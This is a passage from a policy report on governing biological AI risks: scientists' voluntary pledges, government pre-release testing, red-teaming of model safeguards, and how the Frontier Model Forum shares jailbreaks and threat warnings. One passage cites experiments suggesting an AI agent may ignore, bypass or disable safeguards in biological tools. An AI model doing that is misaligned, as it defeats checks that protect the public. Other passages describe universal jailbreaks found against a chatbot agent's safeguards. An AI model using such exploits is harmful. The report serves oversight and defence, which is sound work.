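RAND Europe and CLTR tried to measure that danger in their index. According to Zakaria, the researchers shortlisted 57 tools, then studied the field as a whole, including when and where the tools appeared and which steps towards misuse each kind might affect. They then assessed each shortlisted tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined these assessments into a composite score.

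About half of the 57 advanced tools needed no immediate action, so their lack of safeguards may be quite reasonable. This qualifies the survey figures. The concern is with the 28 tools that RAND rated Red or Amber, especially the eight Red ones that were fully open source.

Chan and colleagues report that 82.5% of the 57 shortlisted tools had at least one open-source component. The finding that most Red tools were fully open needs care because availability seems to have counted towards the score, which would make an open tool more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable closed one. The lack of any correlation between dangerous capabilities and accessibility is better evidence that developers as a group were not doing what the statement asks, because it compares the two directly.

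It is not known whether signatories did better than other developers. The index does not name the tools it covers, and Epoch AI removes information about safeguards from its public database. These precautions are reasonable, but they prevent anyone from using the published data to check whether signatories kept their commitments.

Epoch AI reports that the developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 left certain viral sequences out of the training data. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute, which built Evo 2, and Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale, which built ESM3, both signed the statement. But scientists who already took biosecurity seriously were more likely to sign, so the statement may not have influenced the decisions to exclude these sequences.

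A proper comparison would cover the same research groups before and after March 2024, alongside similar groups that did not sign. Epoch AI offers its safeguard data to researchers with a legitimate interest, so they could attempt this without publishing the names of vulnerable models.

### Should scientists govern themselves?

Supporters of self-governance can argue that the people who build a protein model usually understand its abilities better than a regulator does. The statement says scientists with relevant knowledge should carry out the assessments. Researchers can also move quickly. The Seattle group went from a summit to a published text in under five months and obtained signatures in countries that might never agree on a treaty.

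Many scientists also fear that exaggerated warnings will close off useful research. The statement says that nobody should overstate risks or use them as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. Open models let other laboratories check results and build on them, and a small university may have no other way to use the best tools.

Some supporters of the statement would put controls on later steps instead of on AI research. DailyAI reported that Yann LeCun, an AI scientist then at Meta, backed the statement but argued for regulating the machines that make the molecules. A protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and the statement partly reflects this reasoning, since two of its ten commitments concern DNA synthesis. Controls at that stage depend on good screening of DNA orders, however, and the signatories promised to improve this screening, which suggests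 that they do not consider it good enough yet.

Critics reply that unmonitored commitments restrain only people who are willing to keep them. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that self-regulation is less likely to succeed here than among chatbot makers, because many research groups in many countries build biological tools. Hundreds of laboratories cannot detect one another's violations as easily as a few large companies can, and a group that never signed can release a dangerous model without breaking any commitment.

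DNA suppliers have had a similar experience with voluntary rules. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, one supplier says many firms follow a common screening protocol, but still calls for national standards, oversight and real consequences for those that refuse. Protein designers also have a conflict of interest that the pledge does not remove. They gain users and citations when they release a model freely, and they also judge whether it is safe to release.

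The critics are right about enforcement, but GovAI acknowledges that the number and spread of developers also make compliance with regulation harder. A law in one country would not apply to laboratories elsewhere, and a rule for every biological model would burden hundreds of harmless projects.

*AI and biosecurity* (2024) proposes a compromise in which regulation would at first cover only a narrow set of advanced models. These are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations on very large amounts of biological data, and models trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training runs for biology-specific models used about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of that threshold. For now, the models covered would therefore depend almost entirely on how the rule defines sensitive data.

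For the remaining models, journals and funders could make the existing promises easier to check. The statement already suggests that journals could require authors to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. Journals could also require anyone publishing a new model to state whether they had tested it for dangerous capabilities, with the details kept confidential where necessary. Most of these models come from universities, where careers depend on publication, so this rule would reach many developers who never signed the statement.

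## Government institutes and laboratories that test company models

Protein designers who signed the 2024 statement still judge the safety of their own models. Companies that make general-purpose models do the same, but since 2024 several have also let government scientists test them for chemical and biological risks, often before release. The main testers are CAISI, which succeeded the institute behind the 2024 request for advice, and UK AISI. Some of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories have also taken part.

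### How a test works

Testing begins with an agreement that the company is free to refuse. The US institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In Britain's public agreement, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company offers UK AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models. The agreement lasts 36 months, has no legal force and commits neither side to spend money. It does not specify which models the institute will receive, how long it will have with each one, or whether the company will delay a release if the results are bad.

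The kind of access testers have limits what they can learn. If they use the public version of a chatbot and it refuses a question, they can't tell whether it could have answered. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, had this problem when they gave eight models a set of biology tasks for AI agents (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026, *ABC-Bench*). Three of the models refused the most sensitive task every time, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about those models' ability to do it.

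Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST. Testing such a version shows what a person could do after defeating the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to defeat them. To find that out, testers have to attack the complete system, and they are more successful if they know its design. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI both models without guardrails and unreleased prototypes of the company's safeguards.

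Governments also bring classified knowledge of past attempts to make weapons. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, in which experts from several US agencies give feedback on evaluations, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile, used the government's expertise to develop a classifier, a program that sorts conversations by nuclear weapons risk. Anthropic runs it on Claude's traffic and reports that it seems to work well on real conversations. A chemical or biological version would be harder to build, because far more people have innocent reasons to ask about viruses than about bomb design.

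### Benchmarks and red-teaming

One of the two main methods testers use is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that lets them compare a model with other models and with people. The tasks in ABC-Bench combine biology with programming, and AI companies cite the benchmark in the documents they publish about new models. One task is to write instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did this perfectly in all ten attempts. Instructions from an older OpenAI model worked in all three laboratory experiments, after a person had passed the error messages back to the model.

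Liu and colleagues report that the models beat the median human expert on all three tasks. But the experts had at most five hours for each task and averaged only 20% to 33%, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), UK AISI found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Both findings can be true, since a model may do well at separate steps and still fail to complete a whole project.

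In red-teaming, testers make up their attacks as they go. Few people are good at this in biology. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that most expert red-teamers can't judge how harmful a biological answer is, while most biologists have little experience breaking AI systems. OpenAI pairs red-teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests.

The testers then report to the company, which decides what to do. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders assesses the remaining risk and advises management, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" biological capability until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. "High" means that the model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. Government testers can influence the release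 decision, but they have no vote under OpenAI's procedure.

The public usually sees only a few paragraphs about the outsiders' work in a system card, the document a company releases with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The company writes the card and chooses how much of that work to include.

### OpenAI's work with governments

By September 2025, OpenAI had been working with CAISI for more than a year on evaluations that covered chemical and biological capabilities, according to the company's announcement as reposted in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). In May 2025, UK AISI began test attacks on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI describes this work as ongoing rather than tied to one launch. Continued testing matters because a company can change its safeguards at any time, and a test from before launch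 is weak evidence about the system people are using six months later.

The partnership with Los Alamos was a research study. In its announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) said that earlier tests, which involved only written tasks, had found that GPT-4 gave "mild uplift" in providing information that could help create a biological threat. The new study would have people carry out a safe, standard procedure in a laboratory and fix whatever went wrong. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, could take in images and speech as well as text, so it might help with practical problems that are hard to describe in writing.

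The announcement presents the study as a response to the danger that AI could help non-experts, but the planned participants were experts. The study could have shown that GPT-4o makes skilled biologists more productive, which is useful to know, but not whether it helps novices. Other researchers later ran a trial with novices. A year after the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with Los Alamos on AI in the laboratory, but gave no results.

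In July 2025 OpenAI held a biodefence summit. It had said in June that it would invite a select group of government researchers and non-governmental organisations to discuss dual-use risks and ways to speed up research with its models. NTI's *Risky Business* lists the summit among good practices that other developers could copy. Unlike NIST's public consultation, the summit let participants talk in private. But OpenAI chose the guests, and one of its stated aims was closer partnership with the United States and allied governments, which are potential customers and regulators.

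That second aim has since advanced. In 2026 OpenAI gave government bodies with public-health and biodefence missions access to GPT-Rosalind, a model it offers to trusted partners for defensive biology. The summit's public record contains comparatively little about safety, and no promised safeguard or test that outsiders could later check.

### What outside testers found

The best evidence that outside testing can change a product comes from ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. The agent can browse the web and operate software for its user. Before launch, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts to get past its safeguards, and VentureBeat reports that 16 of the attempts exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. UK AISI also examined the system, with access to the agent's internal reasoning. Red-teamers found seven "universal" exploits, methods that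 defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI fixed the reported problems before releasing the agent.

The fixes improve safety, but they make its final level harder to judge. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that once a company has fixed every vulnerability that testers found, nobody knows how hard the next one would be to find. A second team could try to break the repaired system, and the time it needed would roughly measure the improvement. In OpenAI's own tests, training the model to refuse prevented bad answers to 88% of dangerous inputs in one set and 97% in another, and a separate monitor caught 84% in a third. AI Lab Watch expects sophisticated attackers to do better than these figures suggest.

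OpenAI also changed its own procedures with ChatGPT Agent, treating the agent as having High capability although the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause serious harm. NTI praises this precaution, which OpenAI then applied to GPT-5's reasoning model.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests of a 2026 OpenAI model before its launch, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, the model scored higher than any SecureBio had tested before. It could also reproduce published biological AI tools. A less restricted variant exposed weaknesses in some systems that screen DNA orders.

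These results don't show that OpenAI changed or delayed the model. Testers who break a safeguard give the company a specific fault to repair, but high scores on biology questions partly reflect abilities that customers pay for. The findings mainly strengthen the case for the filters that SecureBio had asked OpenAI to turn off.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's cooperation with the two institutes started with consultations and grew into continuous testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both had access to its systems at several stages of development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic also gave them non-public configurations, early safeguards and classifier data, and changed its defences in response to their findings. Access to early safeguards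 is probably the most useful kind, because a company can redesign a safeguard more easily while it is still a prototype.

The same eWeek article reports that the arrangement faltered in September 2026, when Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release. Only selected organisations in the United States could use the model at first, which reduced the immediate danger. UK AISI can still examine the model later, but it has lost the chance to influence the safeguards before launch.

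In July 2026, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs, announced a programme on "bioresilience". Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) lists three aims that go well beyond testing: preventing misuse, detecting outbreaks and responding to them. It also reports more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with government bodies, biosecurity organisations and research groups.

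Not all of these 15 partners are outside testers. The AZB's *Google DeepMind* names four of them: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, UK AISI, the vaccine coalition CEPI and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. Livermore's project uses AlphaFold 3 to look for antibodies that work against several filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola. The project could be valuable in an outbreak, but it uses DeepMind's technology without testing it. AI News mentions the same four partners in connection with Isomorphic's plans to design drugs quickly during an outbreak.

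UK AISI tests DeepMind's models (Fortune, 2025). But when the two expanded their joint research in December 2025, they chose three subjects outside biology: how to monitor a model's reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its effects on employment.

To address misuse, DeepMind says its staff and outside partners work out who might misuse a model and how, test the model against those threats, add safeguards, and monitor use after release. According to The AZB, the company plans more work over the next six to 12 months on threat intelligence, tests of agents, and the handling of high-risk biological training data.

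Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that DeepMind is giving trusted governments and researchers wider access to some models, in what the company calls "low-risk" restricted releases. Helen King, its vice-president of responsibility, promised that DeepMind would not launch a model that had reached a critical level of capability without suitable safeguards, as quoted in The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. She said that no model had reached that level. DeepMind itself defines the critical level and decides whether a model has reached it.

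| Company | Government partners | Access or contribution on record | Reported effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, UK AISI, Los Alamos | Prototype safeguards, models without guardrails, an agent's internal reasoning | Repairs to ChatGPT Agent before launch |
| Anthropic | CAISI, UK AISI | Models at several stages of development, early safeguards, classifier data | Changes to its defences |
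| Google DeepMind | CAISI, UK AISI, Lawrence Livermore | Priority access for UK AISI; AlphaFold 3 for Livermore's antibody research | None in the July 2026 announcement |

### The arrangements in late 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. With these, five leading developers had formally agreed to give the US government access to their models. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

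The US institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reports that its director lost the job within days of his appointment in April and that his replacement resigned after a few months. CAISSI has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

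CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets. The gap will probably widen, since the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. More funding can pay for more biologists and computing time, but it doesn't give an institute the power to make companies hand over their models.

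Most of these partnerships give chemistry little attention, but that month it got its own benchmark, DualChem. Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, developed it with CAISSI under an agreement from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, DualChem has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions could have a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

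Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even questions they had recognised as dual-use. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale also hopes to learn how much uplift a novice could get. DualChem can't measure this by itself because it tests only the models, not the people who use them. A convincing wrong answer might even set a novice back.

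Companies have no legal duty to submit models for testing under either the American or the British arrangements. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August, but *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test hacking abilities. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, President Trump asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

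British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called in November for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. Companies can choose whether to accept, as the case of Mythos 5.1 had shown two months earlier. The European Union goes further by legally requiring evaluation of the riskiest general-purpose models, but it leaves the testing to the developer.

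### Specialised biological models

Makers of specialised biological models are almost entirely outside this system. The five companies with CAISI agreements are known for general-purpose models, and NIST describes the agreements as covering "frontier" AI. Google DeepMind also makes specialised models, but its memorandum with the British government includes them as a benefit for scientists. It gives British scientists priority use of AlphaGenome, a model of how genomes function, under the heading of scientific discovery, and gives UK AISI access to "frontier models" under the heading of security.

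Governments that choose whose models to test by the size of a company or its computers will miss many of the models that matter, including some behind the field's most striking work. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research institute in California, announced that genome models had helped write complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* explains that in biology a fairly small model can achieve such results if it learns from the right data.

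Tests of general-purpose agents partly fill the gap. SecureBio tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could do protein-design work, which indirectly tested the specialised tools that an agent might use. Such a test does not measure what an expert could do by downloading the same tools and running them without an agent.

CAISSI could hardly examine more than a thousand biological tools on $10 million a year. Starting with the 13 that RAND rated Red would be more realistic, although each might need its own tests. Eight of the 13 are fully open source, so the results would come too late to affect their release. A government institute would do more good by offering university groups confidential tests before they publish a model. Most of these groups could not afford such tests, and they would have less reason than a large company to worry about commercial secrets.

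### Secrecy and independent checking

Secrecy improves these tests because it lets officials use classified knowledge and keeps the questions out of the models' training data. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn from widely circulated ones. A model trained on the questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

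Academics cannot repeat tests they are not allowed to see, and the public has to trust a summary that the company wrote. OpenAI says that its system cards share what it finds, and that it withholds only sensitive details that could help people get around its safeguards. NTI considers the ChatGPT Agent system card valuable for what it reveals about the agent's limitations. The UK AI Security Institute says it works with developers to give governments a better understanding of the risks and to help companies strengthen their systems, neither of which requires the institute to publish much.

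The Associated Press compares AI testing unfavourably with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars, shares the data with the public and sets standards. The comparison is limited because publishing detailed results on biological weapons, unlike publishing crash data, could help people cause harm.

Testers may also be reluctant to criticise a company that can deny them access. Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 may have had nothing to do with criticism, but it showed how little an institute can do when a company refuses. Governments have other reasons to stay on good terms with these firms. The memorandum that gives UK AISI access to DeepMind's models also includes possible help for British schools, public services and scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised money to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to SecurityBrief US, Google has committed $40 million in AI tokens and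 cloud credits to a research programme of the US Department of Energy, which runs Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore.

The British government has tried to limit one such conflict. Its memorandum states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google DeepMind when it competes for public contracts. UK AISI has also shown that it is willing to criticise the industry as a whole, though it would take more courage to criticise one company's model in the week of its launch. In a letter that it published in November 2026 at the prime minister's request, it wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

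In the United States, the pressure could also come from the government. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closer ties with the president might bring the institute more prominence and money. Outsiders cannot tell which view is right as long as the institute publishes nothing.

Much of what outsiders need to know about a test is safe to publish. For every model it tests, an institute could report which version the testers had, how long they had it, whether the company fixed the problems they found, and whether anyone then attacked the fixed version. These facts would help outsiders judge the test far better, and publishing them would not reveal any questions or answers.

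## Information sharing between AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum

When government testers find a weakness in a company's model, they report it to that company. Other companies' models may well have the same weakness, and a user banned by one company can open an account with another. In March 2025 the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed to warn one another about such problems.

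### The members and their agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023 to set up trusted ways for companies, governments and others to share safety information. Amazon and Meta joined later, and these six were still the only members in June 2026. The Forum depends on industry support, has the tax status of a trade association, and has a policy against lobbying.

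The agreement is voluntary. Forum staff spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses, threats and "capabilities of concern". Weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and data poisoning, which is the planting of harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a chemical or biological weapon.

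A company may use information it receives through the Frontier Model Forum only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing tests and building profiles of people who pose a threat. For example, Google could test its chatbot against a jailbreak that OpenAI reported, but could not use the report to make the chatbot more attractive to customers.

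The published definitions describe a threat as something directed at a model, which leaves a gap that matters for biology. Someone who gets answers to dangerous questions from a chatbot without tricking it has not attacked the model and does not clearly fall into any of the categories. The members may read the terms more broadly, since the permitted uses include detecting "potential misuse", but outsiders can't tell because the full agreement is not public.

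### Who receives the information

Information shared through the Frontier Model Forum goes only to member companies, not to government agencies, universities, civil-society groups or other AI companies such as xAI, although xAI has agreed to let the US government test its models. The Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies. By May, the Forum was also exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

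Makers of biological AI models are also outside the Forum's information sharing, unless they work for a member, as the developers of AlphaFold do at Google DeepMind. The Forum's July 2026 brief on agents and biological tools gives a good reason to include them. It cites RAND experiments which suggest that an AI agent may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into a biological tool. A university group that maintains such a tool would want to know if this had happened, but the company that runs the agent, which is most likely to notice, has no regular way to tell the group.

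Outsiders have more influence on the guidance that the Forum publishes. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which sorts safeguards against biological misuse into types, drew on discussions with biosafety and biosecurity experts as well as with members. The Forum has also used the private channel to write guidance on how models should answer dual-use biology questions and to assemble data for testing their answers. In February, it promised to publish more about this work later in the year.

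### How a warning travels

A hypothetical example shows what successful information sharing requires. Two members of the Forum, Alder and Birch, each run a chatbot.

1. Alder's monitoring program flags four accounts that opened in the same week. Whenever the chatbot refuses a biology question from one account, a reworded version arrives from another. *The message stops here if the program looks at each account separately, because none of them seems unusual alone.*
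2. An analyst reads the conversations and decides that one person is probably behind all four accounts and is trying to get round the safeguards. *It stops if the analyst takes the person for a persistent student, or has no biologist to ask.*
3. Alder's lawyers remove the names and the text of the conversations. They keep a description of the pattern and a coded version of the email addresses, which another company can compare with its own records but cannot easily read. *It stops if the lawyers see more risk in sending the warning than in keeping quiet.*
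4. The warning reaches Birch through the Forum. Birch searches its records and finds one of the addresses. *It stops if Birch's staff receive too many warnings to check, or if Alder removed so much that Birch has nothing to search for.*
5. Birch finds that this customer asked its agent to fill in an order form for a DNA supplier. The supplier and the police are not part of the Forum's channel, so Alder or Birch must contact them directly. *It stops if each company assumes that the other has done so.*
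6. The supplier holds the order while officials investigate. They may already know something about the customer from intelligence work. *News of what they find stops here if it is classified, and Alder never learns whether its suspicion was right.*

Most of these failures would come from people making reasonable decisions. An analyst who reported every persistent student would soon exhaust everyone's patience. At the fifth step, however, the warning can go no further through the Forum's channel, and better judgement inside the companies cannot change that. The chain also depends on the customer using a company's service instead of running an open-weight model on a private computer.

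### Legal and practical obstacles

Competition law makes it harder for rival companies to share information, because authorities worry that companies which meet to discuss safety may also agree on prices or release dates. The Forum therefore limits what members may share and passes it through a system that its lawyers designed to comply with US competition (antitrust) law. The two American antitrust agencies set a helpful precedent in 2014, when they announced that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause problems. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clear guidance on what AI companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, which suggests that the companies' lawyers are still cautious.

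To protect trade secrets, members rely on confidentiality and limits on how shared information can be used. They can also describe an attack without describing the model it worked on. This is harder when the attack exploits the design of a safeguard, because members have to explain some of that design to give a useful warning.

Protecting users' privacy requires the kind of editing that Alder's lawyers did. American communications law allows service providers to give the government the contents of messages in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. But a string of odd questions over several weeks is rarely an emergency, and by the time it becomes one, the warning may be too late. Companies can also state in their terms of service that they may report suspected misuse, which makes later disclosure easier to defend.

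Companies worry about liability because a customer they wrongly report might sue, and because a warning would be evidence that they knew of the danger if a disaster followed. The usual solution is a safe harbour, a law that protects companies from lawsuits if they share information according to set rules. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for cyberattacks. It also gives companies an antitrust exemption for this sharing and requires them to remove irrelevant personal details. A jailbreak might count as a cybersecurity threat under the act, but a suspicious biology question probably wouldn't. Such protection also isn't entirely dependable, since Congress let the act lapse for about six weeks in 2025.

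The Forum is also concerned that companies will share less if joining a sharing scheme obliges them to report incidents to regulators. It therefore wants to keep continuous, voluntary sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a specified kind of event. This separation is sensible for near misses and vague suspicions, but it would be a poor reason to keep a serious incident within the industry.

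Information that a company gives to a government agency becomes subject to public-records law. Anyone may ask an American agency for its records, though the agency can withhold classified material and confidential business information. A separate exemption protects information about critical infrastructure that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. Meserole wants agencies to explain when they might have to release what AI companies tell them. Public-records law does not cover messages between private companies, which is one advantage of a private forum over a government office.

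Sharing information can be dangerous even when the law allows it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests on AI models. The public would normally learn the research question, the general method, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks, which may include government agencies, researchers and other developers, would also see detailed methods and descriptions of how an attack might unfold. Details of how to exploit a particular model would go only to those who need to act on them, such as the developer or national-security officials.

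The Forum suggests that a company could share information about such a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months. The time limit prevents companies from withholding the information indefinitely, but disclosure is risky if nobody has fixed the vulnerability by then.

The tiers also make reassuring results easier to publish than alarming ones. Some experts think a developer who claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability should disclose more than usual, so that others can check the claim. If a model turns out to have the ability, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This precaution is reasonable, but it means the public will learn least about the most dangerous models.

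### Evidence that sharing has worked

In February 2026 the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. In May it claimed that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither account gives an example of a weakness that one company reported and another fixed, or mentions an outside audit. The claim is plausible, because a company that receives working jailbreaks has good reason to try them on its own model, but the only evidence for it comes from the Forum, which runs the scheme.

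Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. The practice is somewhat relevant to biological safety, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. US officials estimate that it also costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit.

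Rival companies will evidently cooperate through the Forum when they are all losing money to the same people. A company is less certain to gain from warning the others about a dangerous user, because it does the work and takes the legal risk while much of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. Members still have some selfish reason to send warnings, since an attack involving any one of their chatbots would probably bring strict regulation for all of them. No public evidence shows that a shared warning has stopped anyone from misusing a model for biology.

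### The criticism that members set their own terms

The members of the Forum choose who may join, what they share and how much outsiders learn about it. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that, without seeing the full agreement, it was impossible to examine whether or how the Forum would enforce it. The same person still thought the Forum could be useful, because managers and lawyers who would never let a company publish sensitive safety research might let it share that research privately with a few other laboratories.

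Three of the Forum's members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, now want to extend self-regulation. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to open a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration.

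The proposed AI body would follow the model of FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But brokers who deal with the public must by law belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body would have no such supervision, and nobody has explained what it could do to a company that broke its rules or refused to join. Bill Gates was among those who argued that month that self-regulation would not be enough for AI.

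The Forum defends its confidentiality by arguing that candour depends on trust. Companies will not describe their own failures if they expect a regulator to punish them or a competitor to profit, and a small group with a narrow purpose can build trust faster than a large one. This is a good reason to keep the warnings private, since details of a jailbreak can help an attacker, but it does not justify withholding rules on matters such as enforcement, which pose no such risk. The Forum could publish the agreement and the number of warnings that led to a fix without making any member less willing to share information.

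### Proposals for wider channels

Several proposals would include the government in information sharing. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction, calls for an "AI threat fusion center", an office that would combine what several organisations know. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, wants officials to agree in advance on which events should trigger action. National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes two bills that would bring biotechnology companies into existing security networks. The simplest option is for a company to brief officials on a dangerous capability before it releases the model.

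| Proposal | What would pass between the parties | When | State in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A company tells an agency about a new capability, an emerging threat or early red-teaming results | When the company chooses | Already possible, and voluntary |
| Fusion centre | Companies and agencies combine knowledge of models with intelligence about attackers | Routinely | A proposal |
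| Agreed triggers | Evidence of a specified event sets off a specified action | When the event occurs | A proposal |
| Biotechnology bills | Biotechnology firms take part in existing security organisations and councils | Routinely | Before Congress |

Companies can give early warnings without a new institution, but their willingness to do so depends on how the government responds to bad news. On 12 June 2026, after someone found a jailbreak, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, calling the jailbreak narrow, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman describes the episode as a "pickup game" in which both sides invented the rules as they went along. After seeing this, other companies might hesitate to volunteer alarming results.

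Hersman argues that biology needs its own arrangements. Biological attacks are rare compared with cyberattacks, and much of what the government knows about potential attackers is highly classified. Companies and officials already have ways to exchange information about cyberattacks, but they have no established channel for biological threats. A fusion centre could let people with security clearances compare the government's intelligence with what companies see on their services. In the example of Alder and Birch, it might have connected the companies with investigators at the fifth step and told Alder the result at the sixth.

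Meserole would prefer to strengthen existing channels, because trusted relationships already support them and new institutions take time to build. His argument, made at a hearing on cybersecurity, is persuasive for that field but less so for biology, where, according to Hersman, there is little to strengthen. The testing institute, the main existing link between AI companies and the government, is also in poor condition, since it still has no permanent head. A fusion centre might also deteriorate if an administration lost interest in it.

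Panjabi's idea comes from an episode in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already decided that sustained spread between people would be the sign of an emergency. They checked the data, found no such sign and did not alert the president. For AI he proposes three triggers, each with an action:

- If someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
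- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory, biological design tools should carry watermarks that make their output traceable.
- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires, DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of DNA-synthesis machines should screen more widely.

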